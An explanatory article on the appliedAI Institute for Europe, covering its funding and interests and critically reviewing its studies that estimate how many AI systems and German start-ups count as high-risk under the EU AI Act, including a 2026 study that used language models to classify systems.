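# The appliedAI Institute for Europe and its work on the EU AI Act

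## The organisation, its funders and the law it studies

The appliedAI Institute for Europe ("the Institute") is a German nonprofit company that does research, training and policy work on artificial intelligence. It is best known for studies that estimate how many AI systems count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets rules for AI according to the danger it poses. A company may sell a high-risk system only if it meets a long list of requirements, so the burden the law imposes depends largely on how many systems are high-risk. The Institute also publishes compliance guidance and open-source software, and it lobbies on the Act in Berlin.

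The Institute had about 35 employees in 2025. It belongs entirely to a commercial company, appliedAI Initiative GmbH ("the Initiative"), which sells AI consulting to businesses.

### From a university start-up centre to a joint venture

Andreas Liebl founded appliedAI in 2017 as a division of UnternehmerTUM, according to the *Philosophy* page on the appliedAI Initiative's website. UnternehmerTUM is the start-up and innovation centre attached to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), but is a legally separate company. Its name is a pun on *Unternehmertum*, the German word for entrepreneurship. Liebl joined UnternehmerTUM from the consultancy McKinsey, and had followed 120 start-ups for a year for his doctorate at TUM, according to Knowledge4Innovation's *Andreas Liebl*.

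The chip maker NVIDIA joined as strategic partner at the launch, as Munich Startup reported in *UnternehmerTUM launches Applied AI initiative*. When UnternehmerTUM presented the project to the press, it reported 26 corporate partners, including companies that sell AI, such as Google, and large companies that might buy it, such as Allianz and Siemens. The common aim was to get German business to use more AI.

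In July 2022 UnternehmerTUM spun the division out and brought in the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) as a partner. IPAI is building a 30-hectare district for AI companies and researchers in Heilbronn, a city north of Stuttgart. IPAI (2026) names four initiators: the state of Baden-Württemberg, the city of Heilbronn, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and the companies of the Schwarz Group, which owns the retailers Lidl and Kaufland. In 2021 the state promised up to €50 million and the Heilbronn side at least as much, according to the state's portal Wirtschaft Digital BW. VDE's *A bird’s eye view of the IPAI* (2025) explains that most of the money comes from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which is backed by the billionaire founder of Lidl.

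The two partners joined on equal terms. UnternehmerTUM's subsidiary contributed the appliedAI division, which an appraisal valued at €25 million, and IPAI Management GmbH paid in €25 million in cash. These figures come from REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*, the audit of the Initiative's 2025 accounts. Bruckschlögl (2022), in *AppliedAI celebrates five years of existence*, named the Dieter Schwarz Foundation as the joint-venture partner. That is imprecise about legal ownership, but the cash probably did come from the foundation.

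The same separation created the nonprofit Institute. appliedAI said on its fifth anniversary that the Initiative kept the consulting business, while the Institute took over free offerings such as introductory online courses, a library of AI use cases and an annual map of German AI start-ups. The Institute's articles commit it to promoting science, research and education. One of the tasks they list is publishing content and tools that help organisations comply with the AI Act, which they mention by name.

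### Who runs the Institute and who pays for it

The auditors' reports for 2025 show how differently the two companies are financed. The Institute's report is REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025*.

| | Institute | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit limited company (gGmbH) | Commercial limited company (GmbH) |
| Owner | The Initiative, 100% | UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH and IPAI Management GmbH, half each |
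| Average staff | 35 | 83 |
| Main income | €5.5 million in donations and €1.1 million in programme money | €10.1 million in sales |
| Result | €17,000 surplus | €2.9 million loss |

Liebl manages both the Institute and the Initiative. He has been the Institute's only managing director since Frauke Goll, who had joined him at its head in 2023, left on 1 April 2026. Moritz Gräter, the chief executive of IPAI, signed the Initiative's accounts with Liebl in May 2026, but the Initiative's lobby register entry of July lists only Liebl as managing director. The parent also provides the Institute with personnel administration, finance, events, communications and strategy services under a contract, and charged it €279,000 for them in 2025.

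The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Legal notice*, which dates from before Goll's departure, lists a seven-member advisory board with people from both sides of the joint venture. They include Helmut Schönenberger, a co-founder of UnternehmerTUM, and Reinhold Geilsdörfer, who was managing director of the Dieter Schwarz Foundation when Heilbronn won the competition for the park in 2021.

The Institute's ties to Heilbronn have become closer. Its *About us* page gives its base as "Heilbronn and Munich", and the Institute has had a studio in IPAI's building since 2024. Its registered seat is still Munich.

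Most of the money also comes from Heilbronn. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the Institute's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, shows donations of about €5.5 million for 2024, all from KI Stiftung Heilbronn gGmbH. The name means "AI Foundation Heilbronn", but the donor is legally a nonprofit company, like the Institute. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists IPAI Foundation gGmbH as the only large donor for 2025. Donations that year were again €5.5 million according to the accounts, so this looks like the same donor under a new name, but neither entry confirms a renaming.

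The register does not identify the owners of the donor, the IPAI Foundation. IPAI's *Shaping the future of AI together* lists a staff member for the foundation in IPAI's own team, and IPAI depends mainly on the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The Institute is therefore probably funded largely by the Lidl fortune, though not every step is documented.

Public money is the smaller part of the Institute's funding. In 2025 the Bavarian digital ministry gave it about €1.1 million for a project called "Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger" (Bavarian AI innovation accelerator). The name and funder suggest that this is the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, the programme connected with the Institute's 2026 start-up study. The register entry lists €6.6 million in donations from the IPAI Foundation, but this seems to count the ministry's grant a second time, so the split in the audited accounts is safer to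 use.

The same ministry supports the Initiative through KI Transfer Plus, a programme that helps mid-sized companies adopt AI. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for the Initiative lists this support as about €3.6 million for 2025. This figure is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's accounts, which show only €1.06 million of other operating income, most of it public grants.

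### The interests this creates

The Initiative earns money when companies need help with AI, and the AI Act is one reason they need it. It therefore benefits if the law covers many systems or its scope is unclear. In the management report attached to the 2025 accounts, Liebl and Gräter list the Act's phased introduction among the causes of a 19% rise in German AI consulting that year. They also call "Responsible AI" a growth area, meaning work such as training staff and building governance structures that keep a client's AI in line with regulation.

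The Initiative's customers would mostly prefer a lighter law. The Initiative's stated purpose is "Advancing Europe's industry to compete in the age of AI", and the Institute lists competitiveness and sovereignty alongside trustworthy AI when it describes itself. A large high-risk count also helps anyone arguing that the Act overreaches. So the two interests conflict on what the law should be, but both favour a high estimate of its reach. However, an organisation that promotes trustworthy AI also has some incentive to favour a lower estimate, because it has reason to present the rules as workable.

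The Institute does advocacy as well as research. It reported no lobbying costs for 2024, but for 2025 it reported between €100,001 and €110,000 and the equivalent of one full-time lobbying post. That is only about 2% of its spending, but the AI Act is the one law named in its register entry. In 2025 it sent three submissions on the Act to members of the Bundestag, one of which also went to four federal ministries. On its *Press- & Brand Hub*, the Institute describes its empirical papers as one way it has shared its views on the Act.

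These interests matter most where a system's legal status is doubtful, because the count then depends on the judgment of whoever classifies it. They do not make an estimate wrong. The Institute's main donor does not appear to sell compliance advice, and the Institute gives its results away.

### What counts as high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems into four groups. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others. A third group carries only transparency obligations, such as letting people know that they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act adds almost no obligations for all other systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

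Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system at work, has fewer duties. A software firm that sells a program for screening job applicants is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a program for its own use is both.

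Article 6 contains two separate routes into the high-risk class, and one is enough:

- **The Annex I route** covers products that already fall under EU product law on the Act's first annex, such as medical devices, lifts and machinery. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, which is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Product law must also require an outside body to check the product before sale. Where the manufacturer may certify the product alone, this route does not apply.
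- **The Annex III route** depends on what the system is for. The third annex lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The same model can therefore be high-risk in one use and unregulated in another. A text classifier that sorts customer complaints falls under neither route, but it falls under the Annex III route if a company uses it to rank job applicants.

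Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from being classed as high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a uniform format could qualify, but one that scores the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers decide whether their own systems qualify, but must document their reasoning.

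The exemption was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Negotiators added it later, so a count based on an early draft covers a slightly different class from one based on the final Act. This affects the Institute's 2022 survey and 2023 study, which both predate the final text.

### The Commission's benchmark

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This range is a share of applications, not companies, which is easy to overlook when comparing it with later estimates, including the Institute's.

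A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each application has a probability p of being high-risk, independently of the others, and that a company has n applications. The probability that the company has at least one high-risk application is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of AI applications are high-risk, a company with ten applications has about a 65% chance of having at least one high-risk system. Across the Commission's range of 5% to 15%, that chance runs from about 40% to 80%. These figures assume that a company's applications are independent. They are not, since a recruitment firm, for example, will have several in the same sensitive area, and this lowers the chance. Still, a survey could find that half of all companies have a high-risk system without contradicting the Commission. The share of companies with a high-risk system matches the share of applications that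 are high-risk only if each company has a single AI product.

### The timetable and the draft guidelines

Under the original Act, most high-risk obligations would have started on 2 August 2026. They have not. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and moved them back. The new dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, are:

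- **2 December 2027** for systems on the Annex III route, which mostly stand alone;
- **2 August 2028** for AI embedded in regulated products, on the Annex I route.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that providers can follow to be presumed compliant. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The bans have applied since February 2025 and most of the remaining rules since August 2026.

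Guidance on Article 6 is late as well. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk class by February 2026, but the Commission published a draft in May and took comments until 23 June. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft treats interconnected AI systems as a single system, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk class by splitting a product into modules. Under the draft, a disclaimer also does not keep a system out of the class if people will realistically use it for a high-risk purpose, and the Article 6(3) exemption is narrow. Each of these readings tends to enlarge the class. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU ultimately decides what Article 6 means.

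## The 2022 startup survey and the 2023 study of 106 enterprise systems

The Initiative published two studies of the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it. The first, in December 2022, was a survey of start-ups and investors. The second, in March 2023, sorted 106 business uses of AI into the Act's risk classes. Andreas Liebl wrote both with Till Klein, who led the Initiative's work on trustworthy AI. The Institute hosts the database behind the second study. Both studies used drafts of the Act that later changed, so their percentages do not apply to the law in force.

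### The survey of start-ups and investors

For the first study, Liebl and Klein (2022), in *AI Act Impact Survey*, collected answers from 113 AI companies in six countries between mid-October and mid-November 2022. Fifteen venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, answered a separate questionnaire by early December. The main results were:

- 33% to 50% of the start-ups would class their own system as high-risk.
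- 45% considered their system "general-purpose".
- 51% expected the Act to slow down their AI development.
- 73% of the investors expected it to make European AI start-ups less competitive.

The start-ups answered the risk question only for their flagship product. A third chose high-risk, and including those who were unsure brings the share to about half. Liebl and Klein compared this range with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% and concluded that the estimate did not hold.

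The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The start-ups classified themselves, and only 65% had looked into the Act before the survey. The questionnaire referred them to the two annexes, but applying these takes legal knowledge, such as knowing which products need an outside check. Liebl and Klein acknowledged that they did not know how well the respondents understood the criteria.

The 113 companies were also not a random sample. Six national AI associations contributed to the survey, and the start-ups came from the same six countries, so they were probably reached through the associations' networks. Companies worried about the Act had more reason to respond than companies it barely affects. Even a representative sample of start-ups would not test the Commission's figure, because that figure covers all AI applications, including the many that companies use for routine internal work.

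The investor results come from very few answers. The survey reports the 73% for a sample of 14, but no whole number of firms out of 14 comes to 73%, since ten are 71% and eleven are 79%. Eleven out of 15 would fit, so the 14 may be a misprint. Just before asking about competitiveness, Liebl and Klein told the investors that about 38% of start-ups would be high-risk and another 17% might be, which may have made the answers more pessimistic.

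The cost estimates have a similar problem. Half of the 63 start-ups that gave a figure expected compliance to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, which is almost exactly the range from the Commission's impact assessment that they had just read in the question.

The survey also gives two different figures for the share of start-ups that consider giving up AI or leaving the EU, 16% in the summary and about 12% in the body. The summary may contain the wrong number, since 16% is the body's figure for start-ups that expect the Act to help. The two figures may instead use different denominators. Start-ups could choose several answers and gave 142 in total. Of these, 12% is about 17 answers, which would be 15% of the 113 companies. The question was also poorly worded, because its "neutral" option described compliance costs that outweigh the benefits.

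The 45% figure for general-purpose systems no longer matches a legal category. The questionnaire's definition covered any system for generally applicable functions, such as image or speech recognition. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), places its general-purpose duties on providers of *models* that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A start-up that sells a speech recogniser would usually not have these duties.

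### How the 2023 study classified 106 systems

In the second study, Liebl and Klein (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified the systems themselves. They asked four questions about each one, using a method that the Initiative had developed with partner companies:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines the term?
2. If so, does it fall within the scope of the Act?
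3. If so, does the Act prohibit it?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

The systems came from a free library of use cases that appliedAI had built in a project funded by the German economics ministry. Each entry describes a business problem and the AI that a company used to solve it, based on public sources. Liebl and Klein call the selection random, but they did not draw it from any defined population of AI systems. They obtained this result:

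| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The possibly prohibited system used facial recognition to screen people at an airport. Transparency obligations do not appear as a class because they can apply to both high-risk and low-risk systems.

Liebl and Klein concluded that between 18% and 58% of the sample was high-risk. The 58% is an upper bound that counts every unclear system as high-risk. They expected cautious companies to treat unclear systems this way, but they also reported, based on talks with European institutions, that most of these systems could fall into the lower risk class.

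The 18% figure depends heavily on the mix of systems studied. The library has 8 to 14 systems for each of ten business functions, regardless of how much companies use AI in each. Nine of the 19 high-risk systems are in human resources. Without that function, the share would be 10 out of 96, or about 10%. The study also leaves out AI made for particular industries, such as medicine and car-making, where the Annex I route matters most.

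### Where the 42 unclear cases came from

Four parts of the draft account for 35 of the 42 unclear cases:

| Part of the draft | Unclear systems | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement (Annex III) | 13 | When a company acts "on behalf of" an authority |
| EU product law (then Annex II, now Annex I) | 12 | What counts as a safety component |
| Critical infrastructure (Annex III) | 5 | Which infrastructure is critical, and which AI is a safety component of it |
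| Employment (Annex III) | 5 | What it means to "allocate tasks" |

The other seven cases concerned education, access to essential services, and the administration of justice.

One of the weakest of these doubts concerns a cooking chatbot from the food brand MAGGI, which suggests recipes and can explain how to peel a pineapple. The draft's section on employment and worker management covered AI that allocates tasks on the basis of personal traits. Liebl and Klein reasoned that the chatbot adapts to a user's preferences and then gives instructions, so they could not rule out that it was high-risk. But that section concerns workers, and a customer at home is not one. They counted the case as unclear, even though they write later in the same study that even a food company's employee who uses such a chatbot privately is probably outside the high-risk class.

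It is unclear whether a system that detects damage on freight trains counts as a safety component. Trackside cameras photograph passing trains, and image classifiers look for seven types of damage and alert the maintenance team. The cameras are not part of the train or the railway, so a narrow reading would exclude them, but a wide reading would include them because a missed defect could cause an accident. The same question arises for most predictive maintenance, where software warns that a machine is about to fail.

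However, classifying a rail system as high-risk has less effect than the term suggests. Rail law is in Section B, the second part of the product annex, and the draft did not apply its high-risk requirements directly to products covered by the laws listed there. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this separation, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to such systems.

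In the third example, the study classed two similar systems differently. System 107 monitors transactions at Danske Bank for signs of money laundering and passes suspicious ones to compliance officers. System 108 looks for fraud in payments to the retailer A.S. Adventure and also flags suspicious ones for a person to review. Liebl and Klein classed system 107 as high-risk because it assesses whether someone has committed a crime. They classed system 108 as unclear because they did not know whether a company that looks for crime under a legal duty acts "on behalf of" the police.

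That question also applies to Danske Bank, since neither a bank nor a retailer is a police force. The two systems should have had the same label. Correcting one label would change the lower bound only from 18% to 17%, but the pair shows that the same classifiers could label similar cases differently. The interpretation of "on behalf of" has a larger effect. If the phrase does not cover a company's own compliance work, system 107 and perhaps all 13 of the unclear law-enforcement cases become low-risk, and the range shrinks to between 17% and 44%.

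The study shows other signs of haste. The entry for system 42 combines two unrelated products, a bank's voice authentication and a search function for a shopping website, and the high-risk label fits only the first. Liebl and Klein write that the Commission's draft does not define "safety component", yet they quote the draft's definition elsewhere. They also quote a clause on "critical digital infrastructure" as part of the April 2021 text, although negotiators added those words later. At least one case, a commodity trader's defence against hackers, is unclear mainly because of that addition.

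### A second count from the same period

Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, some of them at the University of Kaiserslautern, did a similar exercise at about the same time in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). They started with 760 AI projects that German companies and researchers had entered in a public database by autumn 2019, then removed duplicates and entries too vague to assess. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar classified the rest independently, meeting after every 50 entries to discuss their differences.

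They assigned a risk class to 514 systems. Of these, 160 (31%) were high-risk, 39 had only transparency obligations and 315 were low-risk. The high-risk share is well above the 18% that Liebl and Klein found, but 98 of the 160 were medical devices, which Liebl and Klein left out. Without them, 62 of 416 systems (15%) are high-risk. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on ordinary business uses, and both figures are near the top of the Commission's range.

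The two studies differ sharply on how many systems are unclear. Hauer and colleagues failed to classify only 21 of 535 systems, or 4%, compared with 40% for Liebl and Klein. Part of the gap arises because Hauer and colleagues dropped many thin descriptions that Liebl and Klein would have counted as unclear. Adding back the 70 that they dropped for this reason during their discussions raises their share to 15%.

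Discussion among reviewers seems to explain much of the rest. The three reviewers initially agreed on only 60.5% of the 514 systems. Usually the computer scientists had misread the law or the legal scholar had misunderstood the technology, and the reviewers generally resolved these differences quickly. Liebl and Klein had lawyers and EU experts review their study, but they don't report how often the people classifying the systems agreed. Much of their 40% probably reflects short descriptions and the lack of a similar discussion procedure rather than defects in the draft.

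The second count does confirm one of their complaints. Eight of the 21 unresolved cases depended on the meaning of "safety component", and three of those involved predictive maintenance. If normal quality checks would catch what the AI misses, the software is arguably not a safety component, but Hauer and colleagues pointed out that companies may drop those checks once they trust the software. Overall, unlike the Initiative, they saw no need to fear over-regulation. Neither sample was representative enough to settle the disagreement.

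### What happened to the proposals

Liebl and Klein proposed a change or clarification for most of the doubts they found. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already addressed several of these doubts in its draft of 25 November 2022, which the study quotes repeatedly.

| Issue | Proposal of March 2023 | Council draft, November 2022 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
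| Critical infrastructure | Use one European definition | Refers to an EU directive on critical entities | Same reference |
| Safety component | Define it clearly, say where a system ends, and focus on AI that is the main or only safeguard | Definition, with examples for infrastructure | Similar definition and examples; no general rule on system boundaries or backups |
| Cybersecurity tools | None of its own; notes the Council's solution | Tools used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of infrastructure | Same rule |
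| "On behalf of" law enforcement | Explain when this applies | No general explanation quoted | No general explanation |
| Money laundering | List the financial laws that create exceptions | Exempts administrative work by tax authorities and financial intelligence units | Same exemption, plus one for certain fraud detection in financial services |

The Act matches the study's recommendations most closely on infrastructure and cybersecurity, but the Council had drafted those rules four months before the study appeared, so they cannot be evidence of its influence. Most of what Liebl and Klein asked for beyond the Council's draft did not make it into the Act. For example, the Act does not define "task" or specify whether AI with a reliable backup is still a safety component.

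The fraud rule is the best candidate for a provision that Liebl and Klein influenced. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the Act, the European Parliament and Council state that AI systems should not count as high-risk if EU law provides for their use in detecting fraud in financial services. This probably removes many systems like 107 and 108 from the high-risk class, although monitoring for money laundering is not quite the same as detecting fraud. The study quotes no such rule from the Council's draft. However, the rule is not the list of laws that Liebl and Klein requested, and no available record connects them to it.

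Liebl and Klein thank employees of the Commission and the Parliament for a "very constructive exchange" and say that experts from the EU institutions checked the study. This shows that they had access to officials and that officials had some influence on the study, but not that the study influenced the law.

The survey's main request, to narrow the high-risk criteria, was not new either. In March 2022 the German MEP Axel Voss asked for a new impact assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). He objected that the Commission's cost estimates assumed a high-risk share of 10%, although the true share was unknown according to the study behind them. He estimated that the sectors concerned made up as much as 35% of the European economy. On 30 November the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) complained that the high-risk categories were too wide. The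 Council adopted its position on 6 December, six days before the survey came out. Its draft already exempted some AI whose output is only accessory to a decision, a forerunner of the Article 6(3) exemption.

### The database and the afterlife of the 40% figure

The Institute opened its Risk Classification Database in February 2023 with the 106 systems. In September 2024 it added the 535 systems from Hauer and colleagues, bringing the total to 641. According to the Institute's slides for the *Risk Classification Database* (2024), almost three in ten systems are high-risk and about one in ten are unclear.

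The unclear share fell from 40% to 10% because the Institute combined 106 systems, 42 of them unclear, with 535 others, of which only 21 were unclear. It did not reclassify the old cases, so the smaller batch still supplies two thirds of the unclear ones, and the fall does not mean that the law had become clearer. The combined high-risk share is equally hard to interpret, because it mixes a sample without medicine with one in which medical devices are the largest high-risk group. The slides still list medicine among the fields that the database leaves out, apparently a leftover from the first study.

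The database has some value as a set of worked examples, since many entries identify the clause that applies and those from the first study often give the reason. The Institute offers it as a reference for companies that need to classify their own systems. Its age is a serious problem for that use, as the Institute acknowledges, because none of the classifications takes account of the Article 6(3) exemption. A company that copies a high-risk label could take on duties it does not have. Copying a lower-risk label could also lead a company to miss duties, because negotiators added some uses to Annex III after the first draft, such as pricing life and health insurance.

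Like the legal text, the cases are old. The first batch comes from a library that appliedAI compiled around 2020 and the second from a 2019 download, so both predate the spread of generative AI. The download contained 760 projects from a German platform, which had 1,305 when *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) examined it.

In 2026, people were still citing the claim that 40% of enterprise AI systems are unclear under the Act, often as if it described the law in force. The figure can't be applied to the final Act, which settled some of the doubts behind it. The exemption in Article 6(3) also removes systems from the high-risk class and creates new borderline cases.

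Companies still struggle with the final text. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems with a web tool based on the adopted Act. In the main test, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with specific questions. Nine of them named the question on EU product law and third-party assessment, which determines whether a system is high-risk under Annex I. In an earlier round with 11 participants, "safety component" was again one of the hardest terms, partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define it differently. Schnitzer and colleagues counted people who had difficulty, not systems without a clear class, so their result cannot replace the 40% figure.

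## The 2026 study of 628 German startups

In 2026 the Institute made a new count, this time based on the adopted text of the Act, and used language models for the first round of classification. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which Till Klein wrote with Philip Hutchinson, Akhil Deo and Shahrukh Azhar Ahsan, covers 628 German AI start-ups. About a quarter of those they could classify have at least one high-risk use of AI. The Institute concludes that the Act reaches further than the Commission assumed, but the data do not show that, because the Commission estimated a share of applications and the study counts companies.

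The study is part of the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator (Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger), a two-year project funded by the Bavarian digital ministry. The ministry's 2025 grant to the Institute was for this project. The Institute leads it with the two large Munich universities and the Technical University of Nuremberg. They offer training, tools and events to small companies, start-ups and public bodies that have to comply with the Act.

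### Where the start-ups came from

The sample comes from the German AI Startup Landscape, a list that appliedAI has published every year since 2018. It had 132 companies in the first edition and 687 in the 2024 edition, which the study used, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's publications page. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *German AI Startup Landscape (2025)* lists 935. To get on the list, a company must:

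- have its headquarters in Germany;
- have started, or switched its core business to AI, within roughly the past ten years;
- have at least two full-time staff, one of them with AI skills;
- have AI at its core or use it heavily;
- look credible, for example through its website and business model.

Start-ups apply directly, or partners nominate them. Experts at the Institute draw up a shortlist, which a jury rates. In 2025 the jury consisted of Deutsche Telekom, NVIDIA, Hitachi, UnternehmerTUM and eleven venture capital firms.

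The study covers all the start-ups on the Institute's own national list and no others, although the Institute writes in its foreword that it covers the entire German AI start-up landscape. *AI Startup Landscape Hesse 2025* (2025), which presents a regional list that the Institute helped to produce, describes the national list as highly selective. The regional list had 237 start-ups in 2025, according to *AI drives startup growth*, while the national list had about 56 in Hesse. It is unclear whether the selection raises or lowers the high-risk share.

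The sample description also contains a small error. The Institute reports that it removed 69 of the 687 start-ups, mostly because they had closed, been acquired or left Germany. That would leave 618, not 628; removing 59 would give the right total. The study also has 69 start-ups that could not be classified, so the Institute may have used that number here by mistake.

### How the classification worked

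The Institute classified the start-ups in five steps:

1. **Collecting use cases.** A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search looked up each start-up and described what its products do. This gave 2,451 use cases, or 3.9 per start-up. Each description covered eight points, such as the intended purpose, the effect on individuals and whether the system is critical for safety.
2. **Labelling.** Five language models received each description, along with a prompt in which the Institute's lawyers and AI experts had set out the Act's rules. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Mistral Large and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose one of seven labels and gave reasons.
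3. **Voting.** The label with the most votes won, and ties went to the lower risk class. If two models chose high-risk, two chose low-risk and one chose transparency obligations, the result was low-risk.
4. **Review.** Two people checked the result independently. If both accepted it, it stood. Otherwise they discussed the case and picked the most reasonable class.
5. **Combining.** Each start-up received the class of its riskiest use case.

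None of the seven labels covered systems outside the Act's scope. The Act does not apply to purely military AI, yet the 2024 list included the defence company Helsing. Such companies are probably too few to change the overall result much.

### What the Institute found

The Institute could not classify 69 of the 628 start-ups. The other 559 divide as follows:

| Highest class of any use case | Start-ups | Share |
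|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency obligations | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |

The 26.3% understates how many start-ups have transparency obligations, because some of the high-risk ones have them too.

The number of unclassified start-ups, 69, does not measure how unclear the law is, because some were left unclassified for lack of information about their products. The Institute gives three examples. A tool that monitors batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product. An agent scans the news, but its website does not show whether it also generates text. A third system tracks human movement on video, and it is unclear whether it can identify people. The makers of the news agent and the motion tracker could answer these questions immediately.

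Other cases depend on details that even a good product description may omit. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk for factory machines but high-risk for wind turbines, which can be critical infrastructure. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

Generative AI start-ups, whose products create text, images or other content, are more likely than the others to have transparency obligations and less likely to be high-risk. Of the 111 in the sample, 66 (59%) have transparency obligations and 14 (13%) are high-risk. Among the remaining 448 start-ups, 18% have transparency obligations and 29% are high-risk. The overall share with transparency obligations has probably risen since, because the 2025 list contains 316 generative AI start-ups, about 130% more than the year before.

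Hutchinson had already studied this group with Frauke Goll and a third co-author in *Generative AI in the European Startup Landscape 2024*, which covered technologies, funding and obstacles to growth across Europe. Founders told them that the Act was complex and would take extra resources.

High-risk start-ups are concentrated in health (for example, medical devices) and transport (for example, autonomous driving). Many others sell products such as recruitment software to all industries. The Institute assigned an industry to only 369 start-ups, so the industry breakdown leaves out a third of those it classified. Among business functions, human resources has the highest concentration of high-risk systems. Transparency obligations are especially common in marketing and customer support.

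The Institute's summary lists business operations, along with human resources, as an area where high-risk start-ups cluster, but the detailed results list operations among the functions with many low-risk systems. Both could be true, since operations is the largest function in the data and could have many high-risk systems even if they make up a small share of its total.

The high-risk label also has less effect on autonomous driving than on medical devices, because vehicle law, like rail law, is listed in Section B of the Act's product annex.

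### How reliable the labels are

The Institute reports an accuracy of 89.6% for its models. It compared the models' class for each start-up with the final class after review:

| Final class | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency | Models: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency obligations | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers agreed with the models' classifications of 501 of 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. But the models classified 197 start-ups as high-risk, and the reviewers kept only 142 of them in that class. Without the review, the reported high-risk share would have been 35% instead of 25%.

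The reviewers also saw the models' label before they decided, so the 89.6% measures how often they left a label in place. People who start from a suggested answer tend to accept it. When Hauer and colleagues had three people classify systems separately, all three initially agreed on only 60.5% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the 89.6% as a measure of legal correctness. The Institute also refined its prompt after looking at early results, and it reports no test on start-ups that it had not used in refining it.

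The reviewers changed 58 labels and lowered 57 of them. They never moved a start-up into the high-risk class. The models may have found every high-risk case, or the reviewers may have had little chance to find the ones the models missed. The Institute writes in one passage that experts reviewed every classification, but in another it refers to "600-plus use cases", which is about one per start-up, not 2,451. If the reviewers checked only the use case that the models had ranked as riskiest for each start-up, they could correct false alarms but would not see high-risk uses that the models had ranked lower.

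The rule for ties may also have lowered the high-risk count. But the Institute did not check whether any system qualified for the Article 6(3) exemption, citing the lack of guidance, and this raised the count. The effect may be small if the Commission keeps the narrow reading of the exemption in its draft guidelines, which came out after the Institute finished the study.

A standard procedure can include a question about the exemption. The web tool that Schnitzer and colleagues tested has one, followed by a question on profiling, and also identifies systems outside the Act's scope. Its users also had the advantage of describing their own systems, whereas the Institute's reviewers relied on websites. Even so, only half of those who answered a follow-up question after the first round felt confident using the tool without help. Users struggled most when a system had many functions or was still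 in development, which is common among start-ups.

Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that classification requires combined legal, technical and industry knowledge. The Institute reached a similar view and considers human review indispensable for now. Its evidence is dated, because all five models came out in 2024 or early 2025 and current ones are far more capable. However, a better model would not help when the website omits a fact needed for the classification.

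### Does the result contradict the Commission?

The Institute writes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% "does not apply to German AI startups" and recommends revisiting the impact assessment. But that estimate is for applications, not companies. If every use case independently has a 7% chance of being high-risk, then with 3.9 use cases per start-up the share of start-ups with at least one high-risk use case is

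1 − (1 − 0.07)^3.9 ≈ 25%.

This is almost exactly what the Institute found, although 7% is near the bottom of the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. The full range would correspond to 18% to 47% of start-ups.

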